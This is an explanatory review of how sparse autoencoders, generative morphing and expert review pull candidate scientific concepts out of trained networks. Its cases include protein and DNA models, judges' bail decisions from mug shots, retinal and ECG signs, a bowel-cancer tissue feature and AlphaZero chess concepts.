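Biohub (2026) trained ESMC on about 2.8 billion protein sequences and released it in May 2026. At the layer Biohub studied most, the largest version represents each amino acid with 2,560 numbers. The SAE rewrites these as 16,384 features, of which at most 64 are active at once.

In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that AI agents using GPT-5 wrote a description of every feature and sorted the features into 14 categories. The features include 3,096 structural patterns, 2,984 sites that bind other molecules and 1,189 features related to catalysis.

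All 16,384 features have descriptions, but people may not understand all of them. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* explains that the agents match features to known biology in protein databases. This is useful for searching, but an agent that looks for the closest known concept may give a new pattern a familiar name. *RumiFold* (2026) used a stricter standard. It trained a separate SAE of the same size on ESMC's representations and labelled only the 21.3% of features that passed a fixed test against Swiss-Prot.

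Biohub used the features to organise the ESM Atlas, a map of 6.8 billion proteins. People can search it for proteins that share features even when their sequences have little in common. Biohub says the map shows evolutionary links that databases had missed, including some between gene-editing enzymes in distant branches of life. These relationships would be new, though the features that connect the proteins could all be familiar.

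Sal Candido, who led the work on ESMC, described another use in an interview for *Behind the Model*, from the software company PipeBio. An AI agent given descriptions of the features active in an uncharacterised protein can often make a good guess at its function. Candido added that the ESMC paper does not go into this, so it is hard to say how often the guesses are right.

Hu and colleagues fitted a simple model to the SAE features of 3,894 microbial enzymes, then used it to sort 974 others into 161 known classes. A list of each enzyme's 64 strongest features gave the correct class 78.9% of the time, and adding the strength of each feature raised this to 85.6%. BLASTp, the standard program for finding similar sequences, got 80.5%, and a model based on counts of three-letter strings got 57.3%.

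The features that best identified each class made biological sense. The top feature for enzymes that break bonds using water describes a well-known arrangement of three amino acids that does the cutting. This supports the descriptions but is not a new finding. Hu and colleagues also list 169,859 groups of poorly understood proteins that may be enzymes, but they found these by searching existing labels for keywords, so the list is not evidence that SAE features can identify unknown enzymes.

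### Viral DNA in bacterial genomes

The same method works on DNA. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2025) describes an SAE trained on Evo 2, a model that learned to predict DNA sequences from many kinds of organism. One feature became active at prophages, which are viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome. It also responded to the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store in their CRISPR arrays as a kind of immune memory.

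Nobody had labelled viral DNA for Evo 2, but the feature was still a rediscovery because biologists had known about prophages and CRISPR arrays for decades and had software to find them. It could lead to something new if it responded to DNA that the software had missed and further tests showed that this DNA came from a virus.

### Headlines and speeches

For text, the outcome is often part of the study from the start. Movva and colleagues (2025) designed HypotheSAEs to find out which properties of a text predict some measurement, such as how many people click on a headline. Peng and colleagues describe three steps:

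1. Convert each text into a representation with a language model, and train an SAE on the representations.
2. Select the features that predict the measurement.
3. Have a language model describe those features, and turn each description into a hypothesis of the form "headlines that contain this receive more clicks".

One test paired news headlines with the engagement they received, and another paired speeches in the US Congress with the speaker's party. The SAEs learned features for headlines about protests, headlines that give instructions, and speeches that criticise Congress for doing nothing. One speech feature responded to people named Katie or Kathryn, which shows why features need to be selected by outcome.

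HypotheSAEs produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several alternatives, including asking a language model for ideas and grouping texts by topic. People who rated the hypotheses also found them more helpful. One comparison isolates the SAE's contribution by skipping it and selecting numbers directly from the language model's representation, and this also did worse.

Protest is a familiar concept, so the possible discovery is the link between such features and clicks or party. Movva and colleagues applied SAEs to chatbot training data in which people choose the better of two answers. People chose toxic answers surprisingly often and tended to reject answers that emphasised environmental sustainability. These concepts are also familiar, but a developer might never have thought to check for them.

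### Scientific images

*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) examines whether SAEs can find visual traits that nobody has specified. Because there is no ground truth for new traits, the paper tests whether the method can rediscover known ones.

Beattie and colleagues used DINOv3, a general-purpose image model that represents a picture as 256 patches. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the patches of ordinary photographs, without labels, and compared its features with the objects that people had outlined in a separate collection of scenes. For 26% of the object types, at least one feature picked out the object reasonably well (an average precision of 0.3 or more). The figure was 8% for two older methods of splitting up data, principal component analysis and semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation,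 and 3% for sorting the patches into clusters.

The same approach recovered parts of fish anatomy. The final test was closer to a real scientific problem. Some subspecies of *Heliconius* butterflies imitate each other's wing patterns, and experts tell them apart by small marks. Beattie and colleagues gave each picture a score for every feature, equal to the feature's highest value on any patch, and ranked the features by

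selectivity = 2 × |AUROC − 0.5|

A selectivity of 0 means the feature separates two subspecies no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. The top-ranked features corresponded to marks that experts already use.

The ranking used only the subspecies names, so a biologist could apply it to two groups whose differences nobody has described. But a feature could also rank at the top because of a confounder, such as darker leaves behind one subspecies. Beattie and colleagues leave the search for unknown traits to future work.

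### Known and unknown concepts

While biologists were reporting thousands of meaningful features, other researchers were losing confidence in SAEs. Peng and colleagues discuss two large evaluations from 2025 in which SAEs performed worse than simple alternatives.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no questions about text, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. They trained some classifiers on a language model's own representations and others on SAE features. The SAE features gave no advantage, even when examples were scarce, unevenly divided or wrongly labelled. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that four simpler methods detected them better than an SAE did. They also found that asking a language model to bring a chosen concept into its answers worked better than strengthening the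 matching SAE feature. After such results, a Google DeepMind team announced that it would give SAE research lower priority.

Peng and colleagues accept these findings but argue that the tests used a task SAEs are poorly suited to. In each test, the researchers knew the concept in advance, so they could train a classifier to look for it in the original representation, which contains at least as much information as the SAE's imperfect summary. A scientist who doesn't know which concept matters can't train such a classifier, but can use an SAE to produce a long list of candidates and check which ones predict the outcome.

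They add that unreliable features are less of a problem for discovery than for detection. Suppose a feature for protest headlines misses half of them. It would be a bad detector, but it could still give a researcher the idea that protests attract clicks. The researcher can then label every headline directly and test the idea without using the SAE again.

The argument explains why both sets of results can be right. It also applies to the enzyme test, where the classes were known in advance. Hu and colleagues did not try a classifier on ESMC's original representations, and the negative results suggest that one might have done at least as well as the SAE features.

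The boundary is less clear than it first appears, though. In their tests of changing a model's answers, Wu and colleagues used the feature that best detected each concept. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) found that the features that respond to a concept in the input are often different from those that make the model write about it. When Arad and colleagues selected features by their effect on the output, SAEs became competitive with methods trained on labelled examples. Part of the earlier failure may therefore have come from how researchers chose features, even though the concepts were known.

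Poor results on known concepts also do not show that SAEs are good at finding unknown ones. The best direct evidence is HypotheSAEs, but Movva and Peng worked on both that method and the paper defending it. Their other main example is a study by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which used a method closely related to the SAE to examine how a language model writes rhymes. When the first line ended in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line. The study found something new about how the model plans, but nothing new about rabbits or rhyme. The work on images provides independent support, but it tested only whether known features could be rediscovered.

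Peng and colleagues also use "unknown" in a weaker sense than a biologist might, to mean that the researcher could not have named the right concept beforehand, even if it is familiar once it appears in the SAE's output. Most of the results so far fit this description. In MIT News (2025) coverage of work on SAEs for protein models, the researcher Onkar Gujral still described learning new biology as something for the future, "when the models get a lot more powerful".

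The argument that discovery tolerates unreliable features applies to false leads but not to omissions. Labelling the headlines directly will expose a feature that does not predict clicks, but it cannot reveal a concept for which the SAE has no feature. Such gaps may be common. In the image study, 74% of the object types had no feature that met the standard, even though people see these objects easily. One way to look for omissions is to repeat the surplus test with the newly named concepts added to the known features.

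## Generating altered inputs and asking people what changed

People can often describe a pattern that is not on any list of variables if they can see it change while everything else stays the same. Researchers therefore create *counterfactual inputs*, artificial inputs that differ from an original just enough to alter the network's prediction. For a network that predicts disease from X-rays, the counterfactual might show the same chest, altered so that the predicted risk rises from 10% to 60%. Ideally, the two images differ only in features the network uses, so people who describe the difference are describing those features.

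Attribution is less helpful with images because it shows where the network is sensitive but not what matters there. *Signal or noise?* (2026) gives an example from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity as a wavy line. If a heat map highlights the T-wave, a bump late in each heartbeat, the important property could be its height, its shape or its timing. The maps also varied between networks trained on the same data from different random starting points, with an average correlation of only 0.52.

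### Why comparing real images misleads

Real images with high and low scores differ in many ways that have nothing to do with the prediction, so showing people these is simpler than generating altered images but less informative. Suppose that photographs vary in 20 independent yes-or-no features, each present in half of them, and that the network uses only one. A high-scoring and a low-scoring photograph differ in that feature and, on average, in 9.5 of the other 19. A viewer who has seen one such pair has about ten equally good explanations for the difference in score.

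In this example, a few more pairs would settle the question, because an irrelevant feature rarely differs in the same direction every time. Real faces are harder because they have far more than 20 features, many of which vary together. A network may also use dozens of features at once, so no single one has to differ in every pair.

Changing the pixels directly does not work either, because adjusting them along the gradient of the prediction usually produces an image that no longer looks like a face. A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) provides a way to keep the images realistic. It consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of numbers, z, into an image, G(z), and the discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to produce more convincing images.

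After training, similar lists should give similar images, so researchers can *morph* a face by changing the list in small steps:

z ← z + η × ∂m(G(z)) / ∂z

Here m is the prediction of the network under study and η is the step size. Each step moves the list in the direction that raises the prediction fastest, and the generator then redraws the face. Subtracting the gradient instead lowers the prediction.

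### Predicting judges from mug shots

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) used this method in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* to study why American judges jail some people before trial and release others. Judges decide within a day or two of an arrest, and the law requires them to base the decision on the risk that the defendant will flee or offend again. The data covered 51,751 arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, where judges jailed a little under a quarter of defendants.

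The network used a defendant's mug shot to predict the judge's decision, not the defendant's behaviour, so the study does not suggest that criminals can be recognised by their faces. If judges react badly to untidy hair, untidy hair will predict jail even if untidy people are no more dangerous than anyone else.

The network predicted judges' decisions from the mug shot alone with an AUROC of 0.625. A model that also used the charge, criminal record, age and sex reached 0.780. Guessing would give 0.5, so the face accounts for 0.125 of the total gain of 0.280, or 45%. It accounts for 3 of the 11 percentage points of variance explained, or 27%. These are shares of what the researchers could predict, and most of the variation in judges' decisions remained unpredictable. Even so, the quarter of defendants with the highest scores were jailed 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with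 the lowest, while the difference between people arrested for violent and non-violent offences was only 4.8 points.

Ludwig and Mullainathan then ran a surplus test. The known features were age, sex, race, skin tone and four traits that psychologists had already linked to judgements of faces: attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. Together these features explained 1.6% of the variance in judges' decisions, and adding the network's score raised this to 3.7%. The researchers also paid people to guess which of two defendants a judge had jailed, and the guesses were right only 51.4% of the time. When the researchers also controlled for these guesses, the network's score kept almost 90% of its original effect.

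Judges might have been using the face as a clue to real risk. Released defendants with higher scores were rearrested more often, but the relationship was only about half as strong as needed to explain how judges reacted. Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively concluded that judges were making mistakes. They could not be sure, because police decisions affect who is rearrested and nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released.

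### Naming the difference

The researchers first tried the method on a feature they already knew. They trained a network to estimate age from mug shots, then morphed artificial faces to raise the network's age estimate. A saliency map for this network highlighted nearly the whole face, which would not have helped anyone guess that the network was estimating age. But people who saw the morphed pairs picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

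The researchers then morphed faces towards higher or lower predicted chances of jail. In one pair, the prediction was 41% for one face and 13% for the other. Each of 54 paid subjects saw 50 pairs and guessed which face had the higher prediction. Subjects learned the right answer after every pair and earned a bonus for each correct guess. At first they did little better than chance, but after 30 pairs they were right 67% of the time.

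This is well above the 51.4% for real mug shots, but the task was also easier. The right answer for real photographs was the judge's actual decision, which the network would predict correctly for only about 62.5% of random pairs. For morphs, it was the network's own prediction, and the researchers had deliberately made the predictions for the two images far apart.

Nearly 40% of the subjects mentioned how well-groomed the person was in their descriptions, using words such as "shaved", "cleaner" and "scruffy". Three research assistants who did not know the study's findings grouped the descriptions into categories. Another 343 people then rated more than 32,000 real mug shots for grooming on a nine-point scale. Better-groomed defendants had lower predicted chances of jail, so the feature was present in real faces as well as the artificial ones.

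To find a second feature, the researchers needed morphs that left grooming unchanged. They paired each jailed defendant with a released one who had the same grooming score and similar skin tone, then trained a new network on these pairs so that grooming could not help it tell the two groups apart. An alternative, training a network to estimate grooming and holding its estimate constant, would have let small errors build up over hundreds of steps. People shown the new morphs most often described one face as heavier, meaning wider, rounder or puffier.

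| | Well-groomed | Heavy-faced |
|---|---|---|
| Share of descriptions that mention it | Nearly 40% | About 22% |
| Variance explained in the network's predictions | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Difference in jailing rate between the lowest and highest quarters | 5.5 points | 7 points |

Judges released well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants more often. Both differences in release rates are larger than the 4.8-point difference between violent and non-violent arrests. The evidence is stronger for heavy faces. Controlling for the known features and people's guesses hardly changed that effect, but it halved the effect of grooming and made it only borderline statistically significant. Some of what people call good grooming probably overlaps with traits that psychologists had already studied, such as competence.

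Ludwig and Mullainathan also asked 15 people who worked for a public defender's office or a legal aid society to predict judges' decisions from real mug shots. They did about as well as the network. But their guesses and the network's score together explained roughly twice as much variance as either alone, so the people and the network seem to have used different information. When asked what mattered in a defendant's appearance, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face. The sample is small, but it suggests that most of these experts, though not all, were unfamiliar with the features.

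A link between a face and a decision could still come from something else that judges notice, such as signs of poverty, drug use or poor mental health. The associations remained after controlling for these, although the controls for poverty and mental health were only other people's impressions of the same photographs. The researchers therefore ran a randomised laboratory test. They morphed artificial faces to be more or less well-groomed or heavy-faced, gave each face a random charge and criminal record, and asked paid subjects which of two people they would jail. Subjects more often chose people with less well-groomed or less heavy faces. The effect of grooming was as large as that of raising a defendant's predicted rearrest risk by 4 percentile points, and the effect of heavy faces was equivalent to 6 points.

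Random assignment rules out hidden differences between real defendants as an explanation for this result. But the subjects were not judges, and a morph that makes a face heavier may also change something else. A field experiment would be more convincing, and for grooming, Ludwig and Mullainathan suggest changing defendants' actual appearance before their hearings.

### The inkblot problem

Ludwig and Mullainathan had outside subjects describe the morphs instead of interpreting them themselves, and looked for descriptions that many subjects gave independently. They did this because experienced researchers looking at morphed faces might think of a good hypothesis that does not come from the network. The same problem arises in a Rorschach test, where people's descriptions of an inkblot reveal more about them than about the ink.

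Each subject viewed a random half of 100 pairs, and the answers did not depend much on which pairs they saw. In that comparison, 35% of all subjects named grooming, as did 31% of those who saw mostly different pairs from another subject who named it.

Agreement among subjects rules out one person's peculiar idea, but they may all have had the same idea beforehand. Most people could suggest that judges are harsher on scruffy defendants without looking at any morphs. Two results make it less likely that subjects were only repeating this idea. They were close to guessing when they first saw the morphs, so they did not start with a useful theory. Controlling for people's guesses about real mug shots also barely weakened the link between grooming and the network's predictions. A stricter test would be to show another group faces morphed in random directions and count how many still mentioned grooming.

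The method also depends on people having words for what they see. Ludwig and Mullainathan accept that it cannot produce a concept that people do not yet understand.

### StylEx and medical images

The mug-shot method changes all the numbers in the generator's list together, so several features may change at once. *StylEx*, which Lang and colleagues used in the earlier eye-makeup example, changes one number at a time, which makes it easier to separate a striking change from a subtle one.

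An ordinary generator might leave out a faint sign of disease, because its images can look realistic without it. StylEx discourages this by training the generator to minimise

realism loss + 0.1 × reconstruction loss + 0.1 × prediction loss

The generator rebuilds real images. Reconstruction loss measures how much the rebuilt image differs from the original, and prediction loss measures how much the network's predictions for the two images differ. If the network relies on a faint sign, leaving it out of the rebuilt image increases the prediction loss.

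The generator had 5,952 adjustable numbers. Lang and colleagues discarded the first 2,048, which tended to produce coarse or unrealistic changes. They raised and lowered each remaining number in 1,000 images and kept the numbers that shifted the network's prediction by more than 0.15 in enough of the images. They did this for eight networks, which made predictions from chest X-rays and photographs of the retina and the outside of the eye. This left 42 attributes, and a panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists discussed 15. The table gives some of them.

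| Prediction | Change that raises it | Panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract | White spokes extend into the lens | Known sign |
| Smoker | Wider veins in the retina | Known association |
| High blood pressure | Narrower arteries in the retina | Known association |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Enlarged left side of the heart | Known sign |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Darker image | Possible confounder: bedside X-rays of sicker patients |
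| High long-term blood sugar | Paler eyelid margin | Possible new sign, perhaps from changes in the eyelid's oil glands |
| Male sex | More visible blood vessels behind the retina | Unexplained, and the opposite of what earlier research suggested |

The known signs are a useful check, because nobody had given the generator information about them. To detect confounders, the researchers also trained most of the networks to predict age and sex. In the eye-makeup example, thicker eyeliner also raised the predicted chance that the patient was a woman, which supports the idea that sex was the confounder.

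The evidence for the possible new signs is weaker than for the features in the mug-shot study. The panel discussed what the attributes might mean, but nobody independently rated eyelid paleness in real photographs and checked whether it was associated with high blood sugar. The blood sugar network was also the least accurate of the eight, with an AUROC of 0.70.

The choice of attributes may also have excluded discoveries. Because time was short, one expert for each type of image chose which attributes the panel would see, partly by whether the change looked physiologically plausible. This screening removes meaningless changes, but it could also remove a real sign that doctors cannot yet explain. Lang and colleagues report that experts could see some changes clearly but could not describe or make sense of them.

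The inkblot problem also arises when a panel explains an attribute after learning whether it raises or lowers the prediction. A pale ring around the cornea is more common in older people, and blood sugar tends to rise with age, so the panel of medical experts expected a thicker ring to raise the prediction of high blood sugar, but it lowered it. The panel then suggested that the screening programme had referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older people who remained were healthier. Plots of blood sugar and eye disease against age supported this. Without such a check, an explanation given after the result is weak evidence, because experts can often find a plausible reason for either direction.

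### Heart tracings

Mullainathan has since applied morphing to ECGs with Ziad Obermeyer and three other researchers. According to the *Peer Review File* (2026) for their paper in *Nature*, they used 441,614 recordings from a Swedish regional health system to predict sudden cardiac death within a year. Doctors can implant a defibrillator to stop many of the heart rhythms that cause such deaths, but according to *Scientific American*, it is hard to know who needs one.

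The podcast Code & Cure describes how the team morphed the recordings using a *variational autoencoder*, a generator that learns by compressing and rebuilding its training examples. It produced realistic heartbeats, which the team altered step by step towards higher predicted risk to make films of the change. The films showed risk signs that doctors already knew and one they did not. In aVL, one of the standard views of the heart on an ECG, the end of the tall spike in each heartbeat became slurred. Patient Care (2026) calls this pattern "previously undescribed".

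The team suspects the slur comes from electrical signals spreading through the heart in a disorganised way, which could set off a dangerous rhythm. This gives cardiologists something specific to measure and test. Fox LA's *AI may spot deadly heart risk in a routine ECG* reports that the researchers also tried the network on patients from the United States and Taiwan. Patient Care says the network still needs studies that follow new patients, and randomised trials, before doctors can use it to make decisions.

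Morphing can also show whether a network uses signs that doctors would expect. *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled ECG Screening for LVSD in LBBB* (2025) examined a network that screens for weak pumping of the heart in people with left bundle branch block, an electrical fault in the heart. Altering one patient's recording to raise the network's prediction mainly made the upward spikes taller and the dips after them shallower. The researchers also found significant correlations between the network's scores and conventional ECG measurements, so they did not have to rely on a single morph.

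### Differences that the generator adds or hides

A morph depends on both the network and the generator, so some visible differences may come from the generator alone. *ExECG* (2026) includes an altered ECG that raised the predicted probability of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from 0.0005 to 0.7712. Some changes were relevant to the disease, but the altered recording also had irregular wave shapes that the disease does not directly explain. A cardiologist who saw only the two recordings might take these shapes for a new sign of the disease.

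Generators also learn which features occur together. Suppose that a network uses only the width of blood vessels in the retina, and that people with wide vessels usually have darker retinas. A generator trained on their photographs may darken the retina whenever it widens the vessels. Everyone who sees the altered photographs might agree that the colour changed, and colour would correlate with the network's score in real photographs, so researchers could wrongly conclude that the network uses colour. They could expose the mistake by changing the colour and the width separately and running each image through the network again.

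Borrowing from real data can limit invented details. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) builds altered ECGs from existing recordings, lines up the heartbeats and tries to change as little as possible. Three cardiology experts assessed the results. However, a method like this has trouble showing a change that no available recording contains.

Missing differences are harder to notice than invented ones. If a generator cannot draw a feature, the morphs will not show it, however much the network relies on it. Even if the generator can draw it, people may not see it, as with the faint patterns in adversarial examples. Lang and colleagues expect StylEx to work well on standardised images such as X-rays but to struggle with ordinary photographs of skin, where the background, angle and distance vary.

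In the mug-shot study, grooming, heavy faces and all the known features together explained only 27% of the variation in the network's predictions. Some of the rest is probably error unrelated to judges, and some may come from features that further rounds of morphing would reveal. The morphs cannot show how much of the rest depends on features the generator cannot draw.

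## Having experts judge, name and learn the feature

Most extraction methods end with a set of examples, such as image patches that activate the same feature or pairs of faces with different predictions. Someone then has to work out what the examples have in common, decide whether it was already known in the field, and explain it well enough for others to recognise it. Paid subjects named the differences in the mug-shot study, and language models drafted descriptions of protein features. In technical fields, experts usually do this work. They can relate a pattern to existing knowledge but may also see what they have been trained to expect.

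### Reviewing examples without conferring

Experts can also see meaning in ambiguous patterns, so each should write a description independently, before learning whether the pattern raises or lowers the prediction. They should see random examples as well as typical ones. People who have learned the description then label new examples, to test whether it lets them recognise the pattern.

Reviewers sometimes agree by luck, especially about a rare feature. If two people each mark 20% of cases at random, they agree on 0.2² + 0.8² = 68% of them. Researchers therefore often report *kappa*, which corrects for this:

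κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For these two reviewers, 68% agreement gives a kappa of 0, 90% gives (0.90 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.69, and 100% gives 1. Even a high kappa shows only that reviewers apply the description consistently. They could all be marking something other than what the network uses, so researchers also need to compare the reviewers' labels with the network's.

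### Tumour cells next to fat

Research on bowel cancer has tested most of these steps. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a network on microscope slides from 3,652 cases of stage II or III cancer. The network predicted death from the disease within five years with an AUROC of about 0.70 in two further sets of cases. Adding the network's score to nine known features, including the tumour's depth and its spread to lymph nodes, raised the AUROC by 0.055 in one set and 0.038 in the other. The known features explained only 18% of the variance in the score.

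To find out what else the network was using, the researchers divided the slides into patches about half a millimetre wide. They sorted the patches into 200 clusters using a separate network trained to measure how similar images are. The amounts of each cluster in a patient's slides explained 73% of the variance in the risk score in one set of cases and 80% in the other.

Three pathologists described sample patches from ten clusters that together explained most of the risk score. They noted that one cluster contained out-of-focus regions, an image flaw that would not have been identified from the statistics alone. The cluster with the highest risk showed small clumps of abnormal tumour cells beside fat, which the researchers named the *tumour adipose feature* (TAF). Its patches had an average risk score of 2.76, compared with 1.03 for patches where the tumour had invaded blood or lymph vessels,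 a well-known bad sign.

Doctors already use tumour depth to predict survival, and a tumour that reaches the fat around the bowel has usually grown through most of the bowel wall. Wulczyn and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only tumours in the same depth category, T3. The feature still predicted survival, so it was not just a measure of depth.

They then tested whether people could recognise the feature by having five people label 200 patches, half of them from the TAF cluster. The two pathologists were right 87.0% and 90.5% of the time and agreed with each other on 93.5% of patches. The other three, who were not pathologists, did slightly better, at 90.0%, 93.0% and 95.5%. The feature is evidently easy to learn, at least when each patch appears alone and half of them contain it.

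Scoring a patient is harder, because a pathologist has to search whole slides and judge how much of the feature is present. L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, tested this on 258 patients from a hospital in Monza, Italy. Two pathologists studied examples from the original research and practised together on some local cases. Without knowing who had survived, each then independently scored every patient as having no TAF, one area, several areas or widespread TAF.

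The pathologists gave the same score 72% of the time. On the simpler question of whether TAF was widespread, they agreed on 90% of patients (kappa 0.69). L'Imperio and colleagues note that pathologists often agree less about established signs. Earlier studies reported kappas of only 0.23 to 0.28 for tumour invasion of vessels on ordinary slides.

After the two pathologists resolved their disagreements, patients they scored as having widespread TAF had a death rate 1.87 times that of patients at the same stage with none (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 2.85). The death rates of patients with one area or several did not clearly differ from that of patients with none (ratios of 0.91 and 1.00, respectively). The amount of TAF may therefore be what matters, and it is harder to score than its presence.

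The study shows that pathologists can learn a feature from a network and then use it without the network, but not how well other pathologists would learn it. Both raters co-wrote the paper and had trained together, so pathologists working only from written instructions might agree with each other less.

### Near the fat or touching it

A name can imply more than the examples support. If reviewers see ten random members of a cluster and all ten share a trait, up to about a quarter of the cluster could lack it, at 95% confidence. Typical examples reveal even less about the rest of the cluster, because they are the members most alike.

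TAF illustrates the problem because pathologists in Augsburg had independently described almost the same feature. They called theirs Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas, or SARIFA. It requires a tumour gland, or at least five tumour cells, to touch fat cells at the advancing edge of the tumour, with no scar-like tissue or inflammation in between. In *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024) checked 175 published TAF patches against this definition.

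Tumour directly touched fat in all 25 of the patches nearest the centre of the cluster, but in only 16 of 25 patches chosen at random from it. Someone who saw only the central patches could reasonably have called the feature "tumour touching fat", which would have been wrong for about a third of the cluster. Even "tumour near fat" does not fit every patch. In some, only mucus from the tumour lay against the fat, and others contained inflammation or nerve tissue that resembled cancer cells. Krogue and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors*, found a similar fat-related cluster and warned that there may be no precise definition that fits every patch in such a cluster.

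A description that fits the whole cluster may still not isolate the part that matters for survival. Reitsam and colleagues examined 138 tumours without direct contact. The 45 patients whose tumours had TAF did not have significantly worse survival than the rest, which suggests contact accounts for most of the risk. But the group was small and survival was slightly worse with TAF, so closeness without contact could still have some effect.

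A name can also imply a theory. "Tumour–fat interaction" suggests that the two tissues affect each other, whereas a slide shows only that they touch. Tumours with either feature had higher activity in two genes involved in handling fat, which gives the theory some support. But a sample with more fat cells would probably show this too, even if the tumour was not responding to them.

Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026), in *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, propose the plainer name "tumour–adipocyte contact". Their meta-analysis pooled seven groups totalling 5,932 patients. Patients with this contact died of the cancer at 1.77 times the rate of those without it (95% confidence interval 1.55 to 2.01). Reported kappas for agreement between raters ranged from 0.77 to 0.92. These results apply to the definition that pathologists wrote, not to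 the cluster from the network. All the studies looked back at existing cases, and the feature still needs testing in patients followed from diagnosis.

Later networks have also identified the same tissue. The 2026 study *Deep learning-based H&E-derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, which covered more than 4,000 patients, found that direct contact was more common in tumours that a network rated high-risk. In 2024, Reitsam and colleagues knew of no tissue feature first discovered by deep learning that pathologists had adopted in everyday practice.

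### Searching AlphaZero for chess concepts

Pathologists could describe TAF in a sentence, but in chess, researchers have tried to teach experts patterns that nobody could describe properly. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, still found many human chess concepts in its representations, so anyone looking for new concepts has to filter out many that players already know.

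Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, represented each concept as a vector, a direction in the network's representation. They wanted concepts that explain a plan several moves long. Before AlphaZero moves, it explores possible continuations and estimates how well each would turn out. For a given position, the researchers compared the continuation it preferred with one it rejected, and looked for the vector v that would

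minimise Σ |vᵢ|, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the representations after t moves of the preferred and rejected continuations. The concept has to be at least as strong in the preferred continuation at every step, and the sum keeps the vector simple by pushing most of its numbers to zero. As written, a vector of all zeros would also qualify, so a program needs another condition, such as a minimum gap in strength.

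Suppose a representation has only three numbers, and the preferred continuation exceeds the rejected one by (1, 0, 2) after one move, (1, 3, −1) after two and (1, −2, 0) after three. Only the first number is higher every time. The simplest vector that gives a gap of at least 1 after each move is (1, 0, 0). The real representations had up to 16,384 numbers, but the problem is *convex*, which means that if no small change can improve a solution, it is the best overall.

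For plans intended to prevent something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also added rejected continuations that branched off later, which made it less likely that a vector would mix several concepts. To find advanced ideas, they searched positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was 75 points higher on the Elo scale of playing strength, which corresponds to scoring about 61% against the weaker one.

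### Filtering for teachable and new concepts

Many of the vectors represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. The first filter kept concepts that AlphaZero could teach to an earlier, weaker version of itself. For each concept, Schut and colleagues collected *prototypes*, positions in which the concept's vector favours AlphaZero's preferred continuation. For the student, they chose the latest version that picked the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of these positions. They then trained the student to imitate the finished program on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

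This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. The paper attributes this to the rule for choosing a student, so the figure does not measure the share of concepts that students tried and failed to learn.

Students trained on prototypes improved faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of training through self-play. But they also improved more when tested on random positions, so part of the benefit may have come from prototypes being good training material in general rather than from the concept they illustrate.

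The second filter compared AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from each through the network and found the main directions in which the representations varied. They then measured how well the first k directions from each set could rebuild a concept:

novelty = ‖v − v_human‖² − ‖v − v_AZ‖²

v_human and v_AZ are the closest approximations to v that can be made by combining the human directions and the AlphaZero directions, respectively. For example, let v be (0, 1), the single human direction (1, 0) and the single AlphaZero direction (0.6, 0.8). The closest multiple of the human direction is (0, 0), which has an error of 1. The closest multiple of the AlphaZero direction is (0.48, 0.64), which has an error of 0.36. The novelty is the difference between the two errors, 0.64. A concept passed only if its novelty was positive for every k the researchers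 tried.

This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would survive the first filter and 17 or 18 would survive both. However, the comparison is biased towards judging concepts novel, because the researchers derived them from AlphaZero's games. Directions from those games should reconstruct the concepts better than directions from human games, even if human players know the ideas well.

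### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept. The grandmasters first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

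| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

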